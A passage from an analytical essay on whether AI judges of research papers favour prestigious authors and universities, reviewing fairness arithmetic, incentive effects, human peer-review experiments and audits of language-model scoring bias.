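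Lippert-Rasmussen's account has a weakness that matters for AI judges. Beeghly imagines a man raised in a closed sect who rides past a protest and silently condemns the gay people in it. He has no reasonable access to anything that would correct his beliefs, so he is using all the information available to him. By Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, he treats the protesters as individuals, which seems absurd. An AI judge that has absorbed an unfair picture of a university from its training text could pass the same test because it has no better information. The requirement to use all available information also has to apply to its developers, who can collect better data.

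The objection to using group information in place of better evidence is much stronger than the objection to using it at all, which is hard to sustain. The stronger objection applies especially to AI judges. Beeghly notes that whether information is reasonably available depends on how hard it is to get. A teacher with 150 essays to mark by Monday may have some excuse for relying on a first impression of the student, but there is less excuse for a model that can reread an argument within minutes. When QwQ-32B wrote that an MIT author's theoretical paper might be more likely to be rigorous, it could have tried to check the paper's rigor instead of guessing from the author's affiliation.

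This leaves the judge who reads a paper carefully and then lets the author's university move the score a little. Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson could both accept that, as long as the university is relevant and the paper gets its proper weight. People who think only the work should count, even here, need a further reason. In a contest, the rules provide one. Outside contests, they can point to who is harmed by the judge's errors and how the scores affect later work.

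### Who bears the errors

Disputes about risk scores in American courts made the uneven distribution of errors famous. As Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, recounts, critics called a tool named COMPAS unfair because it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black offenders than for white ones. Others replied that fairness requires only calibration, so that a given score means the same probability of reoffending in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that explains why the two sides could not both have what they wanted. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who accepts or rejects papers:

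false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group's work that is good. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted work that is good. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of good work that the judge rejects. The false positive rate is the share of weak work that the judge accepts.

The identity follows from counting papers. The good papers that the judge accepts make up a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the judge also accepts (1 − PPV)/PPV weak papers. Multiplying the two gives the accepted weak papers as a fraction of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a fraction of the group's weak papers.

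Suppose the judge has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 papers each. Half the papers are good in one group and a fifth in the other:

| | Half the work is good | A fifth of the work is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers | 500 | 200 |
| Good papers accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Weak papers accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Accepted papers that are good | 80% | 80% |
| Weak papers accepted, as a share of all weak papers | 20% | 5% |

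Accepted papers are equally trustworthy in both groups, and good papers are equally likely to be accepted. But a weak paper is four times as likely to be accepted if it comes from the first group.

The judge could remove that difference only by creating another. If it accepted 5% of the weak papers in both groups and kept the PPV at 0.8, it would have to reject 80% of the good papers in the first group. If it instead accepted 20% of the weak papers in both groups and still rejected 20% of the good ones, only half of the papers it accepted from the second group would be good.

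A blind judge would produce that last result if its error rate on good papers were the same for both groups, and its error rate on weak papers were too. Editors could fairly object that acceptance now means less for one group than for the other. The authors could answer that they had the same chance as anyone else with a paper of the same quality. In practice, the error rates won't match exactly. Weak papers in one group may be closer to the borderline than weak papers in the other, and even a judge that reads both groups equally well will then accept more of them.

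Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for judges who give each paper a probability of being good. The three conditions they considered are that the probabilities are calibrated within each group, that good papers receive the same average probability in both groups, and that weak papers also receive the same average in both groups. A judge can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups contain the same share of good work. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations nearly holds.

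If x is the judge's average probability for good papers and y is its average for weak ones, calibration makes the average over a whole group equal to p, the group's share of good papers. So p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y. If x is below 1, then p/(1 − p) must equal y/(1 − x). That ratio is the same for both groups, so p must be too. The only other solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the judge is never wrong.

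These results concern groups and do not define what any one author deserves. A judge who decides every paper by coin flip has the same error rates in every group but gives nobody a verdict on their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, which depend on how others fare, from non-comparative ones. "They accept weak papers from Cambridge more often than from here" is comparative, whereas "my proof was correct and the judge marked it wrong" would stand even if there were no other authors. What an individual author deserves is mainly about the second kind of complaint, which equal error rates do not answer.

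Equal error rates may not matter much for their own sake either. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". When an AI judge scores authors' work, those outcomes include what happens to their next papers.

### How scores shape later work

In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of well-known scientists to receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. If a judge counts an author's earlier scores, an early success can raise later scores even when the work hasn't improved.

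Suppose two authors always write papers worth 65, but by luck one gets 75 for a first paper and the other gets 55. A judge then correctly values each later paper at 65 but bases 40% of its score on the average of the author's past scores. The second papers get 69 and 61, so 8 points of the original 20-point gap remain. The gap is 5.6 points on the third paper and about 4.5 on the fourth.

In this simple version, the advantage fades. It lasts longer if the early scores have effects outside the formula. The author with the 75 may get a grant or better students and then write better papers. The author with the 55 may leave research, and nobody will find out how good their later papers would have been. If several conferences use the same AI model as a judge, one misreading can also appear in an author's record several times and look like agreement among independent reviewers.

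The incentive argument is that judging people by statistics about their group gives them less reason to act well. Enoch and colleagues take it from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, and it is their main reason for courts to distrust statistical evidence. If 98% of the people at the stadium are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of conviction gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a student who will receive roughly the school's average mark has less reason to write a better essay.

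In 1993, the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modeled how employers' expectations about a group of workers can be self-fulfilling, as in Arrow's models. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect sign of whether they did. Training is worth its cost if it raises a worker's chance of getting the job by enough. An employer who expects few trained workers in a group demands stronger evidence from its members. That can make training not worth the cost for them, so fewer train, which confirms the employer's expectation.

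Members of the groups that average 75 and 55 need raw scores of about 63.3 and 76.7 to pass. Suppose extra work would raise a person's true score from 60 to 70. Their chance of passing would rise from about 30% to 85% in the higher group, but from less than 1% to about 15% in the lower group. If the work is worth doing only for a gain of at least 30 percentage points, people in the higher group will do it and people in the lower group will not.

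But discounting a group's work can also strengthen its members' incentive to improve. For someone who could improve from 70 to 80, the chance of passing rises by about 55 points in the lower group and only 14 in the higher one, where the person would probably have passed anyway. Coate and Loury likewise found that a lower standard can weaken the incentive to train. Discounting therefore discourages a group's members most when the adjusted standard is far beyond their reach, and it may push those just below the standard to work harder. Whether discounting widens the gap between groups depends on where their members start. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* calls for measures of fairness that account for how people change in response to the algorithm.

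The incentive argument counts more strongly against group averages than against a person's own record. Enoch and colleagues concede that if courts considered John's past gatecrashing, he would have more reason to avoid a bad record but less reason to behave once he had one. Similarly, a researcher who expects reviewers to remember careless work has a reason to be careful from the start. But one researcher can do almost nothing about the average quality of their university's papers.

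## The case for comparing AI judges with human ones

If a journal doesn't use an AI judge, a person will judge the paper instead, and people are influenced by names too. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues argue that anyone proposing AI for peer review should compare it with "the documented performance of the status quo", not an idealized reviewer. By that standard, an AI judge that rates a paper slightly higher when it is attributed to Cambridge rather than Savannah State may still be an improvement if the reviewers it replaces would have favored Cambridge by more.

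Porsdam Mann and colleagues also describe other failings of human reviewers. In one experiment, reviewers found on average two of the eight flaws that researchers had planted in a manuscript. Agreement between two reviewers of the same manuscript averages about 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Favoring famous names is only one kind of error, so an AI judge could favor them slightly more than people do and still make fewer mistakes overall.

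### How human reviewers respond to names

Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, wrote a finance paper together. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used it to test reviewers at a finance journal. Because both men wrote the paper, the researchers could show either name alone without inventing an author. According to *Pandora's Box*, Smith's work had about 54,000 citations at the time and Inoua's had 42.

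The researchers invited about 3,300 people to review the paper, and 821 agreed. Of those who saw Smith's name in the invitation, 38.5% accepted, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's. A name can therefore influence who agrees to review a paper. To separate this from its effect on the reviews themselves, the researchers took people who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them a version of the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or none. Among these reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's.

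With human reviewers, the unknown name did worse than no name. With AI judges, however, Popov and Howell et al. both found that adding a person's name tended to help. A human reviewer may take an unfamiliar name as a sign that the author has achieved little, while a model may treat any name as a sign that a real person is behind the text.

Huber and colleagues tested only one paper, with about as large a difference in fame as exists in economics. The reviewers also knew they were in an experiment with many reviews, so they may have been less careful than usual.

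A smaller experiment at an orthopaedics journal comes closer to showing that names can make verdicts worse. In *Single-blind vs Double-blind Peer Review in the Setting of Author Prestige* (2016), Okike and colleagues sent reviewers for *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* a fabricated manuscript that contained five subtle errors and was attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 reviewers, 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The reviewers who saw the names caught no more of the errors, and they rated the methods higher even though both groups could check the same methods.

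Tomkins and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test with real submissions to WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They assigned four reviewers to each paper and let two of them see who wrote it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that, compared with blind reviewers, those who could see the authors had 1.63 times the odds of recommending acceptance for papers by famous authors, 1.58 times for papers from prestigious universities, and 2.10 times for papers from prestigious companies. Both groups reviewed the same papers, so if the famous authors' work was better, the blind verdicts should already reflect that. The experiment had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so it cannot show whether the extra enthusiasm was a mistake.

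In the oldest of these experiments, the American Economic Review spent two years in the late 1980s randomly sending some submissions to referees with the author's name and others without it. Rebecca Blank reported in 1991 that blind referees were more critical and that the journal accepted fewer of the papers they read. But authors at the top universities did about equally well under both systems, as did those at low-ranked ones. The authors who did worse under blind review were mostly at universities just below the top and at institutions outside academia. If names helped in proportion to prestige, authors at the top universities would have lost the most from blind review.

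Observational data fit the idea that visible names also hurt newcomers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 major computer science conferences. Where referees could see authors' names, people new to a conference wrote a smaller share of the articles, even after the analysis accounted for the conference's size, age and reputation. Conferences choose their own review system, though, so those that hide names may differ in other ways that attract newcomers.

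### People and models with the same labels

These experiments tested only people. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked both people and language-model judges to rate how much they trusted answers to health questions on a five-point scale. Professionals had written half of the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the rest. The researchers labeled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated" regardless of its actual source.

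Forty people without medical training each rated how much they trusted 12 answers. Answers labelled as human averaged 3.80 and those labelled as AI averaged 3.67, even though people gave higher ratings to answers GPT-4o had actually written (3.85) than to those by professionals (3.62). All eight language models also gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

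Eye tracking showed that people looked at the label more often when it named a human author, and spent more time on the answer when it named an AI, as if checking it. Sun and colleagues looked for something comparable in open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of its input when it produces a mark. The models gave more attention per word to the label than to the answer, especially when the label named a human. They were also less certain of their marks when it named an AI, spreading the probability over more of the five possible marks.

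The similarity is suggestive, but attention is a weak guide to what determined the mark. When the researchers replaced the label with a meaningless tag, the models gave it even more attention, so attention to a label isn't the same as trust in it. The result for uncertainty is more informative. The models were about as certain with the meaningless tag as with the human label, so "AI-Generated" apparently made them less certain because of what it means.

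Sun and colleagues worry that models trained on human preferences may learn the human habit of favoring answers that seem to come from a person. Their experiment does not test this, and a model could also have picked up distrust of AI writing from ordinary text. A direct test would measure the label's effect on one model's ratings before and after preference training. Wherever the bias comes from, the results undermine the hope that replacing people with models will automatically remove it.

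### AI reviews against paid experts

The strongest recent claim for AI review comes from King and Worthington, who compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before submission. The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared its reviews with the human ones. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

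The AI reviews won between 87% and 100% of the comparisons, depending on the aspect of reviewing, and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. An AI judge may favor AI prose, so King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and asked three former journal editors, who did not know that an AI was involved, to compare ten pairs. According to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), the AI reviews kept their advantage after the rewriting, and the editors preferred them in 26 of 30 judgments. Those 30 judgments cover only ten papers, so they are weaker evidence than 30 separate pairs would be.

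The study provides almost no evidence about reputation, because King and Worthington removed the authors' names from every manuscript. Neither the experts nor Claude could favor a famous author except by guessing who had written the paper. The study also didn't test verdicts on papers. The service asks reviewers to help authors revise, and GPT-5.5 scored the reviews. A model that gives excellent advice could still give a famous author's paper a higher mark. King and Worthington list learned favoritism toward institutions, seniority and fame among the concerns about AI review.

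Still, the result bears on the earlier argument that reputation improves accuracy. Without knowing who the authors were, Claude wrote reviews that editors preferred to those of well-paid experts. A reviewer can do well using only the work itself, at least when finding weaknesses and suggesting improvements.

Critics doubt how far the result generalizes. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays objections that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the aspects on which the reviews were compared, and that the editors may have been judging outside their own fields. Erz nonetheless believes that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts. Other recent comparisons conflict. Dolan describes two. One, which covered 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts, found ChatGPT's comments less varied and less detailed than those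 of the human reviewers. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Review as conferences and journals now practice it

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on the effects of letting reviewers use language models at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Among 16,877 papers whose authors accepted such use, the experiment randomly assigned 1,686 to a strict ban. Reviewers of the other papers could use models to understand a submission and polish their own writing, but not to identify its strengths and weaknesses.

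The choice of rule made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Kim and colleagues also looked at 940 papers that had reviewers from both randomized groups. The two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

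This is good evidence that allowing limited help from AI did not distort scores, but it doesn't show how an AI judge's verdicts compare with a person's. The experiment also did not vary authors' names. Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule reported using one in a way the rule prohibited. A detector of AI-written text classified only about half of the sampled reviews written under the ban as fully human.

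The human benchmark is therefore becoming harder to identify. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and they can flag a review that a person wrote and a model only polished. But if many "human" reviews already contain AI-generated opinions, a comparison between human and AI reviewers is partly a comparison of AI with AI. The experiments on Smith, Inoua and the orthopaedic surgeons show human reviewing more clearly, but the review system they studied may no longer exist.

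Journals differ widely in how much AI use they allow referees. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that the *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft reports with AI if they check the facts and remain accountable. Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, forbids reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript to AI tools, and *Contemporary Accounting Research* bans the tools altogether.

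Some leading economics journals have gone further and adopted the AI tool Refine, which Popov describes as a check on technical quality before publication. Reputation should count least in such a check. Human referees at the American Economic Review see authors' names, so an AI check that received papers without names could reduce the influence of reputation there, even if the same model would favor famous authors if shown their names.

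### Whether the effects can be compared

Comparing effect sizes across experiments is risky, even when all the reviewers are human. The same risk applies to concluding that AI judges are fairer because human reviewers showed large effects. The table converts the results of the human experiments to odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of a favorable recommendation divided by the chance of an unfavorable one. For Huber and colleagues, "favorable" means anything other than rejection.

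| Experiment | Reputation cue | Favorable recommendations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Nobel laureate instead of novice | 77% instead of 35% | 6.2 |
| Huber and colleagues | Nobel laureate instead of no name | 77% instead of 52% | 3.1 |
| Okike and colleagues | Past presidents instead of no names | 87% instead of 68% | 3.1 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Famous authors instead of no names | varies by paper | 1.63 |

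Changing the baseline alone doubles the odds ratio from the Nobel experiment. The practical effect of an odds ratio also depends on the starting chance of acceptance. A ratio of 1.63 raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 5% chance only to about 8%. Odds ratios also don't make a Nobel prize comparable to a post at a prestigious university. Howell and colleagues' audit of GPT-4o-mini also counted recommendations to reject, but it used different papers and names.

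Points on a scale are also hard to compare. Popov found that changing a filename typically moved a model's mark by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but all the marks for his four human-written documents fell between 2.5 and 6.8. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the largest gap between two labels on one document was 0.85 points, or about 44% of the difference between its average marks for the best and worst documents. In a competition for places, a gap that size could matter more than a larger shift from a judge who uses the whole scale.

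A fair comparison would give people and models the same papers, with the same author names, and ask for the same kind of verdict. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison for health answers. A comparison using research papers would also need a trusted measure of their quality.

The choice of human benchmark also matters. Turner quotes the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom, who would compare AI with the typical reviewer a journal can get, who is often tired and unpaid. King and Worthington chose well-paid experts. For reputation, the right benchmark may be a reviewer who doesn't know the author's name, because journals can hide names from people as well as from models, even if some reviewers will guess them. An AI judge that sees names may be less biased than a human who sees them but still more biased than one who doesn't. An author whose correct proof received a low mark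 also still has grounds for complaint, even if other reviewers are worse.

### One judge in place of many

Even if an AI judge is as accurate as the average reviewer, using it everywhere changes who suffers from mistakes. Suppose any reviewer has a 30% chance of misjudging a certain good paper, and reviewers err independently. A majority of three will reject it about 22% of the time. If the author tries three journals in turn, each with three new reviewers, the chance that all three journals reject it is about 1%. But if all three use the same model, and it judges the paper the same way each time, the chance is 30%.

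Wilder, in *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, considers current peer review "a pretty low bar" for AI to clear. But a model may apply a conference's criteria better than most reviewers do and still impose one taste on a whole field, a problem Wilder thinks more capable models will not solve. The randomness of human review at least gives unusual ideas some chance of getting through.

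This objection is weaker for prestige than for taste, because human reviewers share a preference for famous names, and adding reviewers cancels only the errors they don't share. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper because its author is unknown, a majority of three will reject it about 65% of the time. Several human reviewers may therefore protect an unknown author no better than a single model does.

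Popov found that Gemini 4 Argon scored one text 0.24 points higher when the filename contained "Chen" rather than "Sergey", but scored another text 0.35 points lower. Popov suspects that people may have quirks like this too, but different people would probably have different ones. If every journal used the same model, the second text would get the same penalty at each one.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to find and fix. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that researchers can run thousands of swap tests on a model and that developers can then retrain it. Nobody can do that with thousands of volunteer reviewers. But the tests have to include each journal's own papers and instructions, because an average across papers can hide opposing effects, as it nearly did for "Chen".

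## How much authors' names and universities change AI reviews of research papers

In most experiments on AI reviewers, a prestigious university raises a paper's score slightly. The largest experiments used models released between 2023 and early 2025, so their numbers may not apply to the models that conferences can use in late 2026. The experiments still help show which cues matter and when a small change in score changes the decision.

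### The effect of a university

Howell and colleagues had the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini evaluate ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected 402,500 responses, and for all but 2,500 of them the paper was shown with an invented author and a university. In the role of editor, the model scored each paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. In the role of specialist reviewer, it first read abstracts of recent papers in the field, then gave a score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject the paper.

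A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. The scores averaged 82 and 72 out of 100, so the drops were about 0.8 and 0.4 points. Both are small compared with the scores' standard deviations of 10.4 and 7.5 points.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used more papers and models, giving nine models from 2024 and early 2025 252 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference, twelve from each of 21 subfields. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked institutions, once with a man's name and once with a woman's for each institution, which allows 256 comparisons per paper. All nine models favored the highly ranked institutions, though most comparisons were ties. Among papers that ICLR had accepted, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the highly ranked institution the higher score in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked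 one in 7.4%. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. These percentages don't measure how much the scores differed.

The authors' names changed with the country of the institution, so a preference for MIT over the University of Lagos could partly be a preference for American names. Comparing universities within one country avoids this problem. MIT and Savannah State University appeared with the same two names, Liam Smith and Olivia Johnson. QwQ-32B scored 72 papers higher under MIT and 22 higher under Savannah State, and GPT-4o-mini's counts were 51 and 13. The university thus affected scores even when the names stayed the same. However, Savannah State is a historically Black university, so the models may have been responding to more than its rank.

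### Printed scores and the probabilities behind them

Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the printed score the hard rating and the probability-weighted average the soft rating. The soft rating can rise even when the printed score stays the same. The researchers could compare both ratings in seven of the nine models. The difference was largest for Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, which favored the highly ranked institution in 4.3% of comparisons by hard rating and 68.6% by soft rating. The researchers interpret this as a bias that later training has hidden but not removed.

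The soft ratings show only that many ties hide a small difference, not that the models favor prestige more strongly than their printed scores suggest. The researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win and far fewer comparisons end in a tie. The lower-ranked institution's share of wins also rose, from 1.5% by hard rating to 26.6% by soft rating. Leaving out ties, the highly ranked institution won 74% of comparisons by hard rating and 72% by soft rating, and the preference was weaker by soft rating in five of the seven models.

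Printed scores can also exaggerate a small effect. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.52 to a score of 6 and 0.48 to a score of 7. It prints a 6, and its soft rating is 6.48. If naming a more prestigious university changes the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51, the printed score rises to 7 but the soft rating rises only to 6.51. A full-point difference between two universities, like the one between MIT and Savannah State on some papers, may therefore come from a slight change in the model's probabilities.

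### From scores to rejections

The first version of Howell and colleagues' paper, from September 2025, emphasized its finding that papers from less prestigious universities faced a significantly higher risk of rejection, especially in biology. The August 2026 revision weakens this claim considerably. Across all fields, the reviewer recommended rejecting 6.9% of papers from less prestigious universities and 6.4% of those from prestigious ones. This difference of half a percentage point has a p-value of 0.045, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 22.

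That is weak evidence in a study with 65 tests, which examined the effects of prestige, gender and race separately in three fields. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be about 96%. The revision therefore uses the Holm correction. The strongest of the 65 results must have a p-value of at most 5% divided by 65, the next strongest at most 5% divided by 64, and so on.

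After this correction, no field shows a reliable effect of prestige on rejections. In biology, the estimated increase of 1.6 percentage points was not significant even before the correction (p = 0.062). A less prestigious university lowered the editor's scores by 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences, and all three drops remain significant after the correction. For the reviewer's scores, only the 0.5% drop in the physical sciences remains significant.

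Both versions also report that naming any author reduced the reviewer's rejections by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%. This result is less certain than it looks, because the reviewer saw only 500 papers without an author's name. It rejected 8.2% of those and 6.7% of the papers with a name, a difference with a p-value of 0.218 in a simple test. The main analysis reports a much smaller margin of error, probably because it groups the data by author name, which puts all 500 papers without a name in a single group.

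The study was also unlikely to find an effect on rejections, because a leading journal had already published all ten papers. When acting as an editor, the model never rejected a paper in the physical or social sciences. Its overall rejection rate was 10.0% for every type of author, which suggests that it rejected the same biology paper nearly every time. An author's affiliation with a famous university can hardly change such clear-cut decisions. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for unpublished papers, since more of them are borderline.

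Macharla Vasu and colleagues used both rejected and accepted papers. For four of their models, they set a pass mark based on the scores the papers received without an author, then counted how many decisions changed when they added one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding an author from a highly ranked institution changed 16.7% of rejections to acceptances and 10.3% of acceptances to rejections. For an author from a lower-ranked institution, the figures were 10.3% and 17.5%.

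Many decisions therefore changed regardless of the institution's rank. The effect of rank is the difference between the two figures, about 2 to 7 percentage points across the four models. The pass mark may also have been too low. To match ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%, the researchers set the mark at the 31.7th percentile of the scores. If they counted from the bottom, as is usual for percentiles, that mark would accept about two thirds of the papers instead of one third. A stricter mark would make different papers borderline, so the number of changed decisions could be higher or lower at a real conference.

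### Publication records, seniority and gender

You can't tell much about an individual researcher from their university, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested more personal cues. They compared an author with 100 publications at top venues to one with none, and a senior researcher who leads a laboratory to an undergraduate. The table shows results for papers that ICLR had accepted. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of comparisons in which the author or institution named first got the higher printed score, and the second is the percentage in which the other did. The results for publication record and seniority are for authors at highly ranked institutions.

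| Model | Highly ranked / lower-ranked institution | 100 publications / none | Senior researcher / undergraduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 7.9 / 3.2 | 6.3 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 | 20.6 / 6.3 | 15.9 / 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 12.7 / 0.0 | 9.5 / 3.2 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 31.7 / 1.6 | 25.4 / 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 | 20.6 / 6.3 | 15.9 / 4.8 |
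| QwQ-32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 42.9 / 4.8 | 27.0 / 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 17.5 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | 31.7 / 11.1 | 41.3 / 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | 42.9 / 0.0 | 23.8 / 6.3 |

The publication record had a larger effect than the institution in all nine models. GPT-4o-mini favored the author with 100 top publications in 42.9% of comparisons and never favored the author with none. This fits the argument that an author's own record is better evidence than a university's average. But the contrast between 100 publications and none is extreme, so the experiment cannot show whether the models generally give more weight to records than to institutions.

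Sajeva and Merialdo tested whether a weak record hurts more than a strong one helps. They took 500 abstracts in computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and biology, and had a language model invent an impressive and an unimpressive CV for each first author. Four models from 2023 and 2024 then scored the abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. In a separate experiment with 1,000 abstracts, they gave the models the name of a famous researcher in the field.

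The unimpressive CVs had the most consistent effect, followed by the famous names and then the impressive CVs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, showed no significant effect from impressive CVs but one of the strongest effects from unimpressive ones. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was generally the least affected. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more easily swayed because they learn more about authors and institutions in training. This is a guess, since they tested only four models, which differ in much more than size.

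The effect of weak CVs is less certain because of how the researchers chose abstracts for the detailed analysis. Many abstracts already had the top score of 5, so a good CV could not raise their scores. The researchers therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. But any change to a prompt can shift scores a little, and scores near the maximum can hardly move except downward, so an unimpressive CV might lower them just by adding text. Testing a neutral CV or an irrelevant paragraph of the same length would show how much of the drop has nothing to do with the author.

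The evidence on gender is more mixed. Among accepted papers with an author from MIT, five of Macharla Vasu and colleagues' models favored women slightly more often and four favored men. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, gender changed average scores by 0.2% or less, but its effect on rejections depended on the university. The reviewer rejected women 0.6 percentage points more often than men at less prestigious universities and 1.0 points less often at prestigious ones. Neither gap is statistically significant on its own after the Holm correction, but the 1.6-point difference between them is.

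In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) varied the author's gender, institution and prominence on 330 economics papers, producing 8,910 evaluations. GPT, Gemma and Llama models rated papers significantly higher under the names of top male economists or elite institutions than when the papers were anonymous. Because the comparison is with anonymous papers, part of the increase could come from seeing any name at all. Popov also cites Marco Rospocher's *Author metadata affects large language model scores in scientific peer review*, which, judging by its title, found a related effect.

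### Experiments that found no clear effect

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that none of the five open-weight models they tested favored prestigious institutions. The models guessed which quarter of the field's journal ranking each of 200 published papers on organ transplantation came from. Each model judged every paper three times, once with a prestigious institution, once with a less prestigious one and once with none. The differences between these guesses were not statistically significant for any model, although those for Qwen 2.5 came close (p = 0.054).

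Even so, the counts lean in the same direction as those in other studies. The table shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top half of journals.

| Model | Prestigious institution | Less prestigious institution | No institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 187 | 185 | 185 |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 163 | 155 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 24 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 84 | 82 | 76 |
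| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71 | 61 | 57 |

All five models placed slightly more papers in the top half when they saw the prestigious institution than when they saw the less prestigious one (53.6% versus 51.5% overall). Chance could explain the gap of 2.1 percentage points, but so could a small real effect. The experiment was not well suited to detecting a small effect, because a choice among four quarters hides small changes and the statistical test treated the three versions of each paper as separate papers. The less prestigious institution, the Walter Reed Army Institute, is also well known in American medicine.

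The models were also poor at the task. They chose the right quarter 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that puts most papers in the same quarter will show little influence from the author or anything else.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* raises a similar doubt. Authors' names barely changed the reviews in that experiment, but the AI reviewers also missed errors and described figures that nobody had given them. When the researchers supplied the figures, scores rose slightly and the models found fewer errors. So although names had little effect, things other than the quality of the work still influenced the models.

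An older experiment did find a small effect. Shen and colleagues describe a 2024 study by von Wedel and others that combined 30 abstracts with 30 institutions and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to accept or reject each one. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between more and less prestigious institutions. The gap in the transplantation study was similar, so the effects in the two studies may differ less in size than their conclusions suggest.

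### Does identical text make prestige irrelevant?

Howell and colleagues interpret their results as bias rather than a sensible use of evidence. Every version of a paper had the same text, so they argue that "prestige carries no incremental information about the work being evaluated". On this view, an AI judge that scores the versions differently is responding only to status.

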